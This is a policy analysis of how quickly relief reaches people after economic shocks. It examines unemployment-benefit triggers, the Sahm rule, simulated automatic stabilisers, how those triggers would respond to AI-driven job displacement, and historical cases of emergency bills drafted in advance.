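Delays harm people even when a state later pays the missed weeks in full. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General cites a news report about a man who had lost his home and car by the time his benefits arrived. Late payments may also do less for the economy. Equitable Growth's *Getting cash transfer payments to recipients faster boosts household spending* reports that households spent more when they waited less time between hearing of a payment and receiving it, both in the United States and in trials in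 Kenya and Malawi.

Other people received nothing. Some Americans gave up because they couldn't get through to an agency or found the application too hard. Official data did not count them, but the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General cites survey evidence that there may have been millions. *Social protection and informality in Latin America during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that emergency transfers in ten Latin American countries could reach most of the poorest fifth of households but left many in the next two fifths uncovered. A debate about the next programme could easily give fraud too much weight, because auditors can study records of fraudulent payments but have almost no records of the people who never got through.

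### Benefit systems in 2026

Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to prevent fraud and improve unemployment insurance systems, then took back half of it in 2023. States used the money for better identity checks and new software, among other things, and many can now verify a claimant's identity online or at a post office. These improvements should make it easier to keep basic fraud checks running during a surge in claims.

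Staffing is harder to fix. Federal grants for running the state agencies largely follow the number of claims, so they shrink when unemployment is low, as it is now. A federal reform plan, described in a later report by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, put adequate administrative funding first among its areas for action and proposed changes in the law. But agencies would still have to recruit and train people after a shock began. No surge in claims since the pandemic has tested whether the new systems can cope.

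The 2020 figures are therefore still the best guide to how fast the country could get money to people. If Congress passed a relief law tomorrow, the IRS could probably send one-off payments within one to three weeks, even though it lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. Most states could probably add a flat supplement to existing benefits in two or three weeks. A supplement based on each person's former wage could take much longer in states with old computer systems.

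A benefit for people outside unemployment insurance would probably take at least a month to start. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people with little work history as well as the self-employed, so a similar programme could help graduates who cannot find a first job. Applicants in 2020 had to give a Covid-related reason for being out of work, and that rule would need to change. Requiring proof that AI was the reason would cause the same problems as in Trade Adjustment Assistance. A programme that paid people regardless of why they were out of work would cost more, but states could start it sooner.

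## Automatic triggers

A trigger lets a legislature pass a relief law before a shock, when members have time to debate it and agencies have time to prepare. This removes the decision lag, but some recognition lag remains because statisticians need time to measure the damage.

A trigger needs a statistic, a threshold, a benefit to switch on and a rule for switching it off. It also has to allow for publication delays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported the November unemployment rate on 4 December, and the December rate is due on 8 January. The survey normally covers the week that includes the 12th of the month, so someone laid off just after the November survey week will not appear in the figures for more than seven weeks. Data can also be missing altogether, as when a government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting data for October 2025. A trigger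 that relied on that month would have needed a substitute.

Early figures can also be wrong. The November release cut the estimate of jobs added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. Revisions to the unemployment rate are usually smaller, which is one reason to base a trigger on it.

### Extended benefits

The main automatic support for unemployed people in the United States is the extended benefits programme, which adds up to 13 weeks of payments, or 20 in the worst conditions, after regular benefits run out. The trigger all states must use is based on the insured unemployment rate, the number of people receiving regular benefits as a share of all workers the insurance covers. States can also adopt optional triggers, some of which use the ordinary unemployment rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) describes these triggers, which all use averages over 13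 weeks or three months.

| Trigger | Minimum rate | Comparison with the same period in earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, required | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | 6% | None | 13 |
| Ordinary rate, optional | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Ordinary rate, optional | 8% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 20 |

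If I is the insured rate now, and I₁ and I₂ are the rates one and two years earlier, the required trigger is on when

I ≥ 5% and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂)/2

Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate rises from 2 per cent to 5.5 per cent and stays there. To pass the comparison with earlier years, the rate must reach 2.4 per cent in the first year and 4.5 per cent in the second, so the benefits are available in both. In the third year it must reach 6.6 per cent, so the benefits stop even though the state has as many claimants as before. This became a serious problem after the 2007 recession, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states include a third earlier year in the comparison.

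The required trigger also depends on the share of unemployed people who receive benefits. The National Employment Law Project's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* reports that fewer than 30 per cent did in 2023, and fewer than 13 per cent in Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia. If 13 per cent receive benefits, the insured rate reaches 5 per cent only when roughly 38 per cent of workers are unemployed. A larger share claim benefits in a recession, because more of the unemployed have been laid off, but the threshold is still very high for these states.

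High thresholds make the programme slow to start even where states use the ordinary unemployment rate. The national three-month average did not reach 6.5 per cent until about November 2008, 11 months after the recession began. Some states reached that threshold earlier and others later, but Congress had already passed a separate temporary extension that June.

During the pandemic, the programme switched on in every state except South Dakota, according to People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021), but it switched off too early in many of them. California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Were Turned Off Prematurely* (2021) explains that the insured rate leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. The rate therefore fell as long-term unemployment grew and more people moved to extensions. Between autumn 2020 and April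 2021, extended benefits ended in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them. The California Policy Lab found that 20 to 30 per cent of claimants in some of the worst-affected states had been on extended benefits.

When a state triggers off, all payments stop immediately, even for someone who has received only two of the 13 weeks. In 2021 many people could move to the temporary pandemic extension, but there may not be one next time.

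The threshold at which benefits switch off matters a good deal. Congress let its temporary extension of unemployment benefits expire at the end of 2013. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* counts the states that would have offered longer benefits after that date if the benefits had lasted until unemployment fell to a set level.

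| Year | Benefits end at 6% | Benefits end at 5.5% | Benefits end at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27 states | 33 states | 37 states |
| 2015 | 14 states | 21 states | 29 states |
| 2016 | 7 states | 11 states | 21 states |

### The Sahm rule

A trigger based on the change in unemployment can react sooner than one based on its level. Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed such a trigger while she was an economist at the Federal Reserve. In the version now known as the Sahm rule, A is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, and the rule signals a recession when

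A − (lowest A in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

In the 2007 recession, it reached this value in February 2008, about nine months before the national rate averaged 6.5 per cent. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reports a current reading of 0.00.

Sahm wanted the government to make a lump-sum payment to individuals, whatever their income, as soon as unemployment rose by half a percentage point. The payments would total 0.7 per cent of GDP, or about $210 billion in the American economy of 2025, which is roughly $760 for each person aged 16 or over. Further annual payments would follow only if the total rise reached 2 percentage points.

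An automatic trigger would save time partly by letting agencies prepare. In 2008 the Internal Revenue Service estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress settled the details, and it could not send payments during the busiest part of the tax season. It was much faster in 2020, but an agency that knows the rules years ahead can also work out how to reach people who don't file tax returns.

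Sahm also wanted to avoid repeated votes on whether to continue support. The payroll tax cut of 2011 and 2012 took three laws, and it expired when the unemployment rate was still 2.7 percentage points above its level before the recession.

### A simulated stabiliser for the last two recessions

The United States has never tried a scheme like Sahm's, so the best evidence on how one might perform comes from simulation. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, simulated what would have happened after 2007 and 2020 if automatic cash payments to households had replaced the relief laws Congress passed. They kept existing stabilisers, such as regular unemployment benefits, in the simulation.

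Their scheme starts when the unemployment rate rises by at least half a point in three months. They allow one month for publication and another for payment, so if U is the unemployment rate in month t, payments begin in the first month when

U(t−2) − U(t−5) ≥ 0.5

The unemployment rate in month t−5 becomes the base. For each percentage point that unemployment is above the base, the government pays out 1 per cent of GDP at an annual rate, and adjusts the amount every month. Payments stop when the latest published rate falls below 5 per cent.

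To estimate the effects, Dynan and Elmendorf first subtracted the estimated effects of the actual relief laws from the economy's recorded path. They then added the automatic payments month by month. Each round of payments raised output and reduced unemployment, which in turn reduced later payments. The calculation used a few rules of thumb:

- A dollar paid to households adds 83 cents to demand in total, or 49 cents at the height of social distancing in 2020.
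- A 1 per cent fall in output raises the unemployment rate by half a point.
- Extra demand does not affect inflation while output is below the economy's capacity. For each 1 per cent that output rises above capacity, inflation rises by 1 point at first and by 5 points once output is more than 1 per cent above it.

The scheme is slower than Congress was in both recessions, but its payments last longer.

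| | Recession from 2007 | Recession from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First actual stimulus payments to households | May 2008 | April 2020 |
| First simulated payments | July 2008 | May 2020 |
| Last simulated payments | After mid-2015 | Early 2022 |
| Cost of actual laws | $1.3 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| Cost of simulated payments | $2.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Over the two recessions together, the government would have borrowed $4.7 trillion for stimulus instead of $6.4 trillion. The next table compares unemployment and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, in the fourth quarter of each year.

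| Year | Unemployment, actual | Unemployment, simulated | Inflation, actual | Inflation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.9% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2011 | 8.6% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2020 | 6.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

After 2007, more than doubling the stimulus would have lowered unemployment by about half a percentage point. After 2020, the automatic scheme would have kept inflation down, but about 2.7 million more people would have been out of work at the end of that year. Doubling the scheme's payments would have reduced unemployment almost as fast as the actual laws did, with no more inflation than the smaller payments. The larger version would have cost $3.3 trillion after 2020 and $4.4 trillion after 2007.

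In March 2020 Congress acted without waiting for the unemployment figures, but the scheme would have had to wait. It would have made its first payments in May, based on March's small rise in unemployment, and its formula implies that they would have totalled only about $14 billion. Large payments would not have come until June, when the total would have risen to about $200 billion, or roughly $600 per person if divided equally. The CARES Act supplement alone gave each unemployed claimant $600 a week from the spring. Broad payments are a poor substitute for unemployment benefits because they also go to many people who have kept their jobs.

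The inflation results depend heavily on the assumptions. Dynan and Elmendorf chose the relationship between output and inflation so that the pandemic laws explained about half of the excess inflation in late 2021 and 2022. They also tried other assumptions, with these results for the end of 2021:

| Assumption | Unemployment | Inflation | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 5.5% | 3.5% | $1.9 trillion |
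| Stimulus half as effective | 5.2% | 4.5% | $1.7 trillion |
| Stimulus half as effective again | 5.6% | 2.4% | $2.1 trillion |
| Inflation responds one-tenth as much to high demand | 6.0% | 4.4% | $2.2 trillion |

In the last row, the pandemic laws did little to raise inflation, so replacing them with automatic payments would have done little to lower it.

Assuming that stimulus is half as effective removes the scheme's benefit in the recession that began in 2007. The government spends $3.3 trillion, and unemployment at the end of 2010 is 9.7 per cent, slightly higher than the actual rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the stated method. If the actual laws were also only half as effective, the scheme's advantage should shrink by about half, not disappear.

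The claim that the rule would have started payments only twice in the past 25 years also appears to be wrong. Unemployment rose from 4.6 per cent in July 2001 to 5.3 per cent that October, which would have met the condition. The country was in recession then, so this would not have been a false alarm, but the simulation leaves out the cost of a third round of payments. The design also benefits from hindsight, because Dynan and Elmendorf tested it only on recessions they already knew about.

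### Testing triggers against an AI shock

Recessions usually raise unemployment quickly. *The Damage Done by Recessions and How to Respond*, by Boushey, Nunn and colleagues, reports that the unemployment rate rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in each of the four recessions before the pandemic. AI could cause a rise of similar size, but over decades. The 2026 paper by Dynan and colleagues sets out four scenarios for the American economy, without giving their likelihoods. In the table, the participation rate is the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one.

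| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Unemployment | Participation | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | No change | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | No change | No change | The richest fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Up 1 point over 10 years | Down 1 point over 10 years | The richest fifth |
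| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Up 2 points over 30 years | Down 4 points over 30 years | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

The table compares the two scenarios with job losses against different triggers, starting from November 2026's unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent. For simplicity, it assumes that unemployment rises steadily and that there are no recessions. The thresholds of 5.5 and 8.5 per cent are the lowest and highest in a pending bill to reform extended benefits. The last column assumes that the whole 2-point rise happens within one year.

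| Trigger | 1 point over 10 years | 2 points over 30 years | 2 points in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Never | Never | Month 4 |
| Dynan and Elmendorf's rule | Never | Never | Month 3 |
| Three-month average of 5.5% | Never | 2049 | Month 10 |
| Three-month average of 8.5% | Never | Never | Never |

The dates refer to the month the data describe, and the data are published a few weeks later. Over 30 years, unemployment rises by less than 0.07 points a year, which is too slow for the Sahm rule, since it needs a rise about seven times as fast. The 5.5 per cent trigger does switch on, but only after three-quarters of the increase has happened. The existing optional 6.5 per cent trigger for extended benefits would not switch on in any of these cases if every state followed the national rate.

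State triggers would work somewhat better if AI affected some places more than others. In a state where unemployment was already 5 per cent, the slow 2-point rise would bring the rate to 5.5 per cent in seven and a half years. But extended benefits also require the rate to have risen enough from earlier years. At 6.5 per cent, a state's rate must have risen by about 0.6 points within two years, and a rise of 0.07 points a year would fall far short.

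Even when unemployment rises quickly, rules that measure change eventually switch off if the jobs never return. Suppose unemployment rises to 6 per cent within a year and stays there. The Sahm rule switches on in month 4, but its signal disappears by month 23 because the higher rate has become the baseline. Sahm's own proposal partly avoids this by using the total rise in unemployment to decide on later payments.

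Dynan and Elmendorf's scheme has the opposite problem. Its payments stop only when unemployment falls below 5 per cent, which would never happen, so the government would keep paying out 2 per cent of GDP, about $600 billion a year. A scheme meant for recessions would become permanent without any debate about whether people wanted that. Its formula also assumes that unemployment reflects weak demand, whereas in the AI scenario output is higher than it would otherwise have been.

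Triggers based on unemployment miss most of the job losses in the permanent displacement scenario, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Applied to today's population, the scenario's changes would leave nearly 14 million fewer people in work but add only 2.7 million to the unemployed. The other 11 million would have left the labour force.

### Participation, wages and labour's share of income

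Changes in labour force participation can have a large effect on the unemployment rate. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent, while participation fell from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent. If participation had stayed at 62.5 per cent and the actual number of people in work in November 2026 had been the same, the unemployment rate would have risen to about 5 per cent.

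A trigger that corrected for participation might therefore be close to switching on now. That could be a false alarm, because participation also falls when the population ages or more young people stay in education. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of this distortion but leave out many new graduates, the group with the clearest signs of harm from AI so far. A separate measure of people in their early twenties who are neither working nor studying would be more useful, although its smaller sample would make monthly figures less reliable.

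Wages are a poor trigger on their own. When low-paid workers lose their jobs, the average wage of those still employed goes up, as it did in April 2020. If firms stopped hiring juniors, average pay could rise for the same reason. Tracking the same individuals' pay over time would avoid this, but it would still miss people who never found a first job.

In the permanent displacement scenario, a trigger set at a 5-point fall in labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers, would switch on after about a decade, well before the 5.5 per cent unemployment trigger. The economy is about 9 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. If labour's share starts at 60 per cent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, it falls to 60/1.09, or 55 per cent, by then and to about 44 per cent after 30 years.

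Dynan and colleagues suggest using capital's share as a trigger for public purchases of company stock, so that the public would receive part of the profits. It suits that purpose better than triggering unemployment benefits, because profits can rise without anyone losing a job. It also comes from national accounts, which are published later than employment figures and are often revised substantially.

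None of these statistics shows whether AI is responsible. Dynan and colleagues warn that separating AI job losses from others would be especially difficult because the technology affects so much of the economy at once. A trigger could use the reasons that employers give for layoffs, but those reasons would become less reliable once money depended on them. A firm might blame AI to get help for its staff, or avoid mentioning AI to escape a tax. A trigger based on the damage itself, as in unemployment insurance, would not need to establish whether AI was responsible. A compromise would require evidence of structural change, such as a mass layoff or falling employment in an occupation, but not proof of its cause.

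These problems suggest using more than one trigger. A rapid rise in unemployment could start temporary payments within months, while a slower measure, such as working-age employment over several years, could start retraining or longer support. A slow trigger can also wait for revised data. Nobody has tested such a combination on past displacement, so its thresholds would at first be guesses.

### Objections to automatic rules

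The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in July 2024, when it reached 0.53 but no recession followed. Sahm's scheme would have paid out about $200 billion in response. Designers can reduce this risk only by making the trigger slower to respond. In 2007 the economist Martin Feldstein proposed starting stimulus when employment had fallen over three months. Elmendorf and Jason Furman found that waiting for three such readings in a row would have avoided some brief false starts but also delayed help in real recessions.

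False alarms cost less if the benefit goes only to people who need it. If extended unemployment benefits began by mistake in a healthy economy, few people would have been unemployed long enough to claim them. A cheque for every household costs the same even if the alarm is false. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for extended unemployment benefits and a higher one for universal payments.

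Automatic payments could also stimulate the economy at the wrong time. If an oil shortage raised both unemployment and prices, they could make inflation worse. Dynan and Elmendorf cite an estimate by Olivier Blanchard that changes in demand account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in unemployment over two years, so stimulus would often be the right response to higher unemployment but sometimes a badly wrong one. They suggest that a future trigger could also account for inflation. That might protect the economy, but it could also cut off payments to displaced workers because of price rises they didn't cause.

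Cost is a stronger objection to large universal payments than to triggers in general. Sahm accepts that automatic payments would probably not pay for themselves and might require higher taxes in good years. The simulated saving of $1.7 trillion over two recessions assumes that Congress would have passed no relief laws of its own. If Congress had added even half of its spending to the automatic payments, the total would have been more than the government actually spent.

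Longer unemployment benefits can also discourage people from looking for work. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) used five decades of trigger data and found that extensions had minimal effects on the wider economy when benefits were already long, as after 2007, but substantial effects when they were shorter. Evidence from the post-2007 extensions may therefore understate the side effects of a trigger that acts early, when benefits are still short. But searching harder does little good if there are too few jobs, as there would be in the permanent displacement scenario.

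Politicians may dislike automatic rules because they get less credit for a benefit that arrives without a vote. Sahm suggests a compromise in which Congress settles the amounts and prepares the payment systems in advance, then, once the trigger is met, votes on whether to start payments. This would shorten the implementation lag and remove arguments over details. But it would bring back the decision lag, since opponents could block the second vote or demand something in return for it. A better compromise would be to start payments automatically and let Congress vote to stop or enlarge them. Members could still take credit for doing more, and payments would continue if Congress deadlocked.

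A later legislature can also weaken a trigger, possibly just before people need it. In August 1981, a month after a recession began, Congress abolished the national trigger for extended benefits and stopped counting people on those benefits in the insured unemployment rate. It also raised the main state threshold from 4 to 5 per cent from September 1982. In 2021, the change in the count was still cutting off benefits early. States have also limited their own commitments. During the pandemic, 13 adopted more sensitive triggers but let them lapse when the federal government stopped paying the full cost.

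Other automatic rules have lasted much longer. Social Security pensions have been linked to prices since the 1970s, and tens of millions of recipients would notice a change. A trigger that is off most of the time has few current beneficiaries to defend it. The filibuster and the president's veto protect it somewhat, because repeal needs a new law. They protect it less when a president and small majorities in both chambers want cuts, since they can use reconciliation, as Congress did in 1981.

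## Whether bills drafted in advance pass sooner

To create a trigger, Congress has to pass a law before a shock, when few voters are asking for one, but drafting a bill and keeping it ready requires no vote. The argument for drafting in advance is that legislators in a crisis adopt whatever is already written, so a detailed draft shortens the decision lag.

Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* applies this idea to AI. It predicts that a populist backlash will leave no time for careful design, and so argues for drafting and debating good policies years ahead. Otherwise, it warns, politicians will resort to blunt measures such as a halt to new data centres. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, similarly argues that a rushed Congress sets aside any reform that takes time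 to work out.

Few proposals for responding to AI's economic effects are detailed enough to count as draft bills. Brookings, a research institute, describes them as an "ideas soup" rather than a plan. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* invites people to submit ideas of 500 to 1,000 words. The new center will test some of these in opinion polls or develop them into longer briefs, which someone would still have to turn into bills.

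Friedman's remark is about which policy gets adopted, and a draft could affect that without making a law pass any sooner. Three emergency laws that drew on earlier preparation help test whether such preparation speeds up passage. The table also includes the CARES Act, which had precedents but no advance draft.

| Law | Earlier preparation | Text reaches legislature | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
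| Emergency Banking Act | One part fully drafted months before | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 0 |
| US bank rescue | Treasury memo of April 2008 | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Draft bill for a flu pandemic | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 |
| CARES Act | Precedents only | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 |

### The Emergency Banking Act

By early March 1933, Americans were withdrawing cash and gold so fast that many states had closed or restricted their banks. President Roosevelt took office on 4 March, closed every bank in the country two days later, and on 9 March asked Congress for a law to reopen the sound ones. The House passed the bill unanimously, the Senate passed it by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that night. Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* credits the text to Treasury staff working under President Hoover and reports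 that many members of Congress never had a chance to read it.

*Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969) gives a more complicated history. Awalt supervised the national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency and helped prepare the bill. His account, with one date from the Cato Institute, shows how old each of the bill's four main parts was.

| Part of the Act | Origin |
|---|---|
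| Presidential power over banks and gold | A 1917 law that Hoover's advisers considered using in January 1932 |
| Officials to take charge of weak banks and reorganise them | A complete draft that Awalt kept locked in his office |
| Government purchases of bank shares | An idea that a banker put to Hoover in March 1932 |
| Emergency currency backed by banks' assets | Discussions at the Treasury on 6 March 1933 |

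Awalt had written his draft because a few creditors could block the reorganisation of a closed bank, but there had been no earlier chance to pass it in Congress. The emergency currency plan was only three days old when it became law on the same day as Awalt's draft, so having his draft ready probably saved a few days of work at most. Those days mattered because every bank was closed. Awalt wrote his account 25 years later and may have overrated his own contribution, but he also describes how much of the bill he and his colleagues put together that week.

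Another document from the same week had to wait for politicians to agree. Officials drafted a proclamation to close the banks on the night of 2 March, but Hoover would sign it only if Roosevelt approved and promised to call Congress, and Roosevelt refused to commit himself before taking office. On 3 March officials also drafted a resolution for Congress, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold that day. Roosevelt signed a proclamation on 6 March with almost the same text as an earlier draft.

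Preparation helped more after the Act passed. Examiners normally inspected national banks twice a year, so Awalt's office already had a good idea of which ones were sound. On 8 March, before Congress had the bill, he asked the chief examiners to sort every national bank into groups by that evening. The first banks reopened on 13 March. Officials knew much less about state banks, particularly those outside the Federal Reserve System. A second act, dated 24 March, provided for direct Federal Reserve loans to state banks (*Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, 1933), apparently filling a gap left by the first.

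### The bank rescue of 2008

On 15 April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed, the Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel completed a plan called "Break the Glass". It proposed that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, and it listed alternatives such as buying shares in the banks. Swagel later said the Treasury saw no prospect of Congress granting such powers until the crisis became much worse.

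Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy $700 billion of assets and bar courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congressional negotiators turned it into a bill of more than 100 pages that released the money in stages, created oversight bodies and limited executives' pay. The central power to buy assets was already in the April plan, but Congress wrote most of the final text in September.

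The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans opposed it, although a Republican president had asked for it. The Dow Jones share index fell 7 per cent that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 votes to 171. The bill gained 58 votes after the market fall and the concessions, while the Treasury's plan hardly changed.

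After the law passed, the Treasury changed its plan. On 14 October it announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on bank shares, one of the April alternatives, because buying assets would take too long. It could switch quickly because the law gave it broad powers, which many members had disliked in the original proposal.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation, passed in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, an opinion article, blames the slow reform of the financial system after 2008 on a shortage of "off the shelf" ideas. But Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one of the act's main features, a consumer protection agency for financial products, in 2007. Her proposal influenced the act but did not make it pass quickly.

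### Britain's Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise exposed gaps in the country's plans, and officials began drafting a Pandemic Influenza Bill for use in an emergency. They did not finish all of the follow-up work, partly because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

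Officials based the Coronavirus Bill on the flu bill, and ministers introduced it on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it in one day without a vote on its principles, and it became law on 25 March. It had more than 300 pages, too many to write from scratch in the few weeks available. Its measures to bring retired doctors and nurses back to work and to simplify the registration of deaths dealt with problems that flu planners had studied for years. Parliament did not have the flu draft to compare with the bill, so it is hard to say how much of the draft survived.

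The economic measures were newer. The chancellor announced the furlough scheme the day after ministers introduced the bill, so the government had to add a clause allowing the tax authority to run it. This clause did more to protect incomes than any other part of the Act, and little of it came from the flu draft. The government imposed England's first lockdown under a public health law from 1984.

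Britain's law took nearly as long as the CARES Act (six days versus eight), even though only Britain had a draft. The comparison is rough because the laws had different contents, but in both countries nearly everyone wanted to act, and officials could write a simple economic measure in days.

### The unemployment bill that has waited since 2021

Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet published a discussion draft of a detailed plan for unemployment insurance in April 2021. They introduced a bill in October 2023 and a new version in July 2025. In October 2026, Wyden introduced a related bill that would offer up to 52 weeks of benefits if unemployment jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026).

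The plan barely changed between its two introductions. The 2023 version, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023), would have required every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace 75 per cent of a worker's former wages. It would also have paid $250 a week to unemployed people whom the existing system does not cover, and $25 a week for each dependant. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) gives the same figures. Prices had risen by about 5 per cent in between, so the $250 allowance was worth about $238 in 2023 money. The bill would protect the allowance against inflation only after becoming law.

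The 2025 text corrects many of the faults that stopped extended benefits too early after the pandemic:

- It drops the rule that a state's insured unemployment rate must be higher than in earlier years.
- It counts people on extended benefits when calculating that rate.
- It lets people finish their extended benefits after the trigger switches off.
- It has the federal government pay the whole cost instead of half.

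Extended benefits would also start sooner. A state could begin paying 13 extra weeks when the state or national unemployment rate averaged 5.5 per cent over three months, or when the national rate met the Sahm rule. The maximum would rise in steps to 52 extra weeks at 8.5 per cent.

The $250 allowance may be the bill's most important provision for an AI shock. It would be open to self-employed people and to graduates looking for a first job, and would normally last 26 weeks, or longer when unemployment was high. Congress had to create a programme for many of these people in March 2020, whereas with this bill most of the legal text would already exist.

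The bill's main problem was a lack of votes. None of the 2023 version's six Senate cosponsors was a Republican, and Republicans controlled the House. By July 2025 they controlled both chambers and the presidency. Unemployment was about 4 per cent both times, so they were under no pressure from high unemployment to reconsider.

The best opportunity to pass the overhaul was in 2021, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers and Wyden chaired the Senate committee responsible for unemployment insurance. Unemployment was still about 6 per cent that April. But temporary pandemic benefits were due to last until September, which reduced the pressure for a permanent change. Democrats left the overhaul out of the large social spending bill that the House passed in November. The whole plan might not have qualified for reconciliation anyway, because some of its rules for states could have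 had too little effect on the federal budget.

### Why the successful cases mislead

People remember the flu draft because a pandemic arrived. Otherwise it would have stayed in a government file, like an unknown number of other emergency bills. Nobody has a complete list of these drafts, so nobody can calculate how often they become law or how long that usually takes.

The successful drafts also had other advantages. In 1933 the banks were closed and the president's party had large majorities. In 2008 the financial system seemed close to collapse. Britain's government had a large majority in 2020, and the opposition supported emergency powers. Any of these laws might have passed just as quickly if it had been written that week.

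A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose there are ten severe crises and ten mild ones. Legislatures act within a month in 80 per cent of the severe crises and 10 per cent of the mild ones, whether or not they have a draft bill. Officials foresee severe crises better, so they have drafts ready for seven of the severe crises but only three of the mild ones.

| | Severe crises | Mild crises | Share with a law within a month |
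|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ready | 7 | 3 | (7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 10 = 59% |
| No draft | 3 | 7 | (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 31% |

Drafts seem to almost double the chance of a quick law even though they have no effect.

A fairer comparison would be between bills considered by the same politicians during the same crisis. The House passed a $3 trillion relief bill in May 2020, but the next large relief law still took until December. This case suggests that having a finished text does little to speed up passage when the parties disagree. Drafting in advance could still help when they agree and the policy is complicated.

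*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* claims that no major modern American economic policy was built before the disruption it was meant to address. If so, drafting bills may be the most that governments can realistically do in advance. The claim is probably too strong, however. Congress created unemployment insurance in response to a crisis, but the program has protected people in every recession since the 1930s.

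### What a draft can save

Lawmakers can often bargain while officials write the text. When they do, a finished draft shortens the decision lag only if writing would have taken longer than bargaining. If a bill takes two weeks to write and seven months to negotiate, having it ready saves almost no time. Drafting temporary benefits in advance saves little time in any case, since Congress wrote the CARES Act within days.

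Drafting in advance could save more time when the programme is new and permanent. Designing Social Security took about as long as passing it, so a complete and accepted plan in June 1934 might have halved the 14 months between Roosevelt's promise and his signature. This is an upper limit, because the officials who designed the programme also settled disputes that would otherwise have come up in Congress. The Affordable Care Act took just as long as Social Security, despite years of preparation.

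Cost estimates can also be prepared before a shock. Members of Congress usually want one from the Congressional Budget Office before they vote on a large bill, and a new benefit with complicated rules can take weeks to assess. But the estimate would need updating after the shock, because a $250 allowance would cost far more at 8 per cent unemployment than at 4 per cent.

Agencies could use a draft to plan software, forms and staffing, but they have little reason to spend money on a bill that may never pass. The 2025 unemployment bill set 1 January 2027 as the deadline for most of its changes, which would have given states at most about 17 months to prepare. That date is now less than a month away, so Congress would have to choose a new one, and states would still need most of those 17 months. Congress could remove this delay only by passing the law early or paying states to prepare before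 it passes.

A bill drafted in advance still needs votes, and publishing the draft can help win them. Supporters can then recruit allies, find mistakes and get other politicians used to the idea, which Kingdon considered essential before a policy window opens. Awalt's locked draft and the Treasury's confidential plan had none of these benefits. But publication gives opponents years to organise, and the Treasury also worried that news of its plan could frighten the markets it was trying to protect.

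### A draft for the wrong crisis

The Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's flu plans assumed the virus would spread whatever the government did, so officials had given little thought to closing much of the economy or paying people to stay at home. The draft bill was still useful, but a government that trusted it too much could have been slow to notice what it left out.

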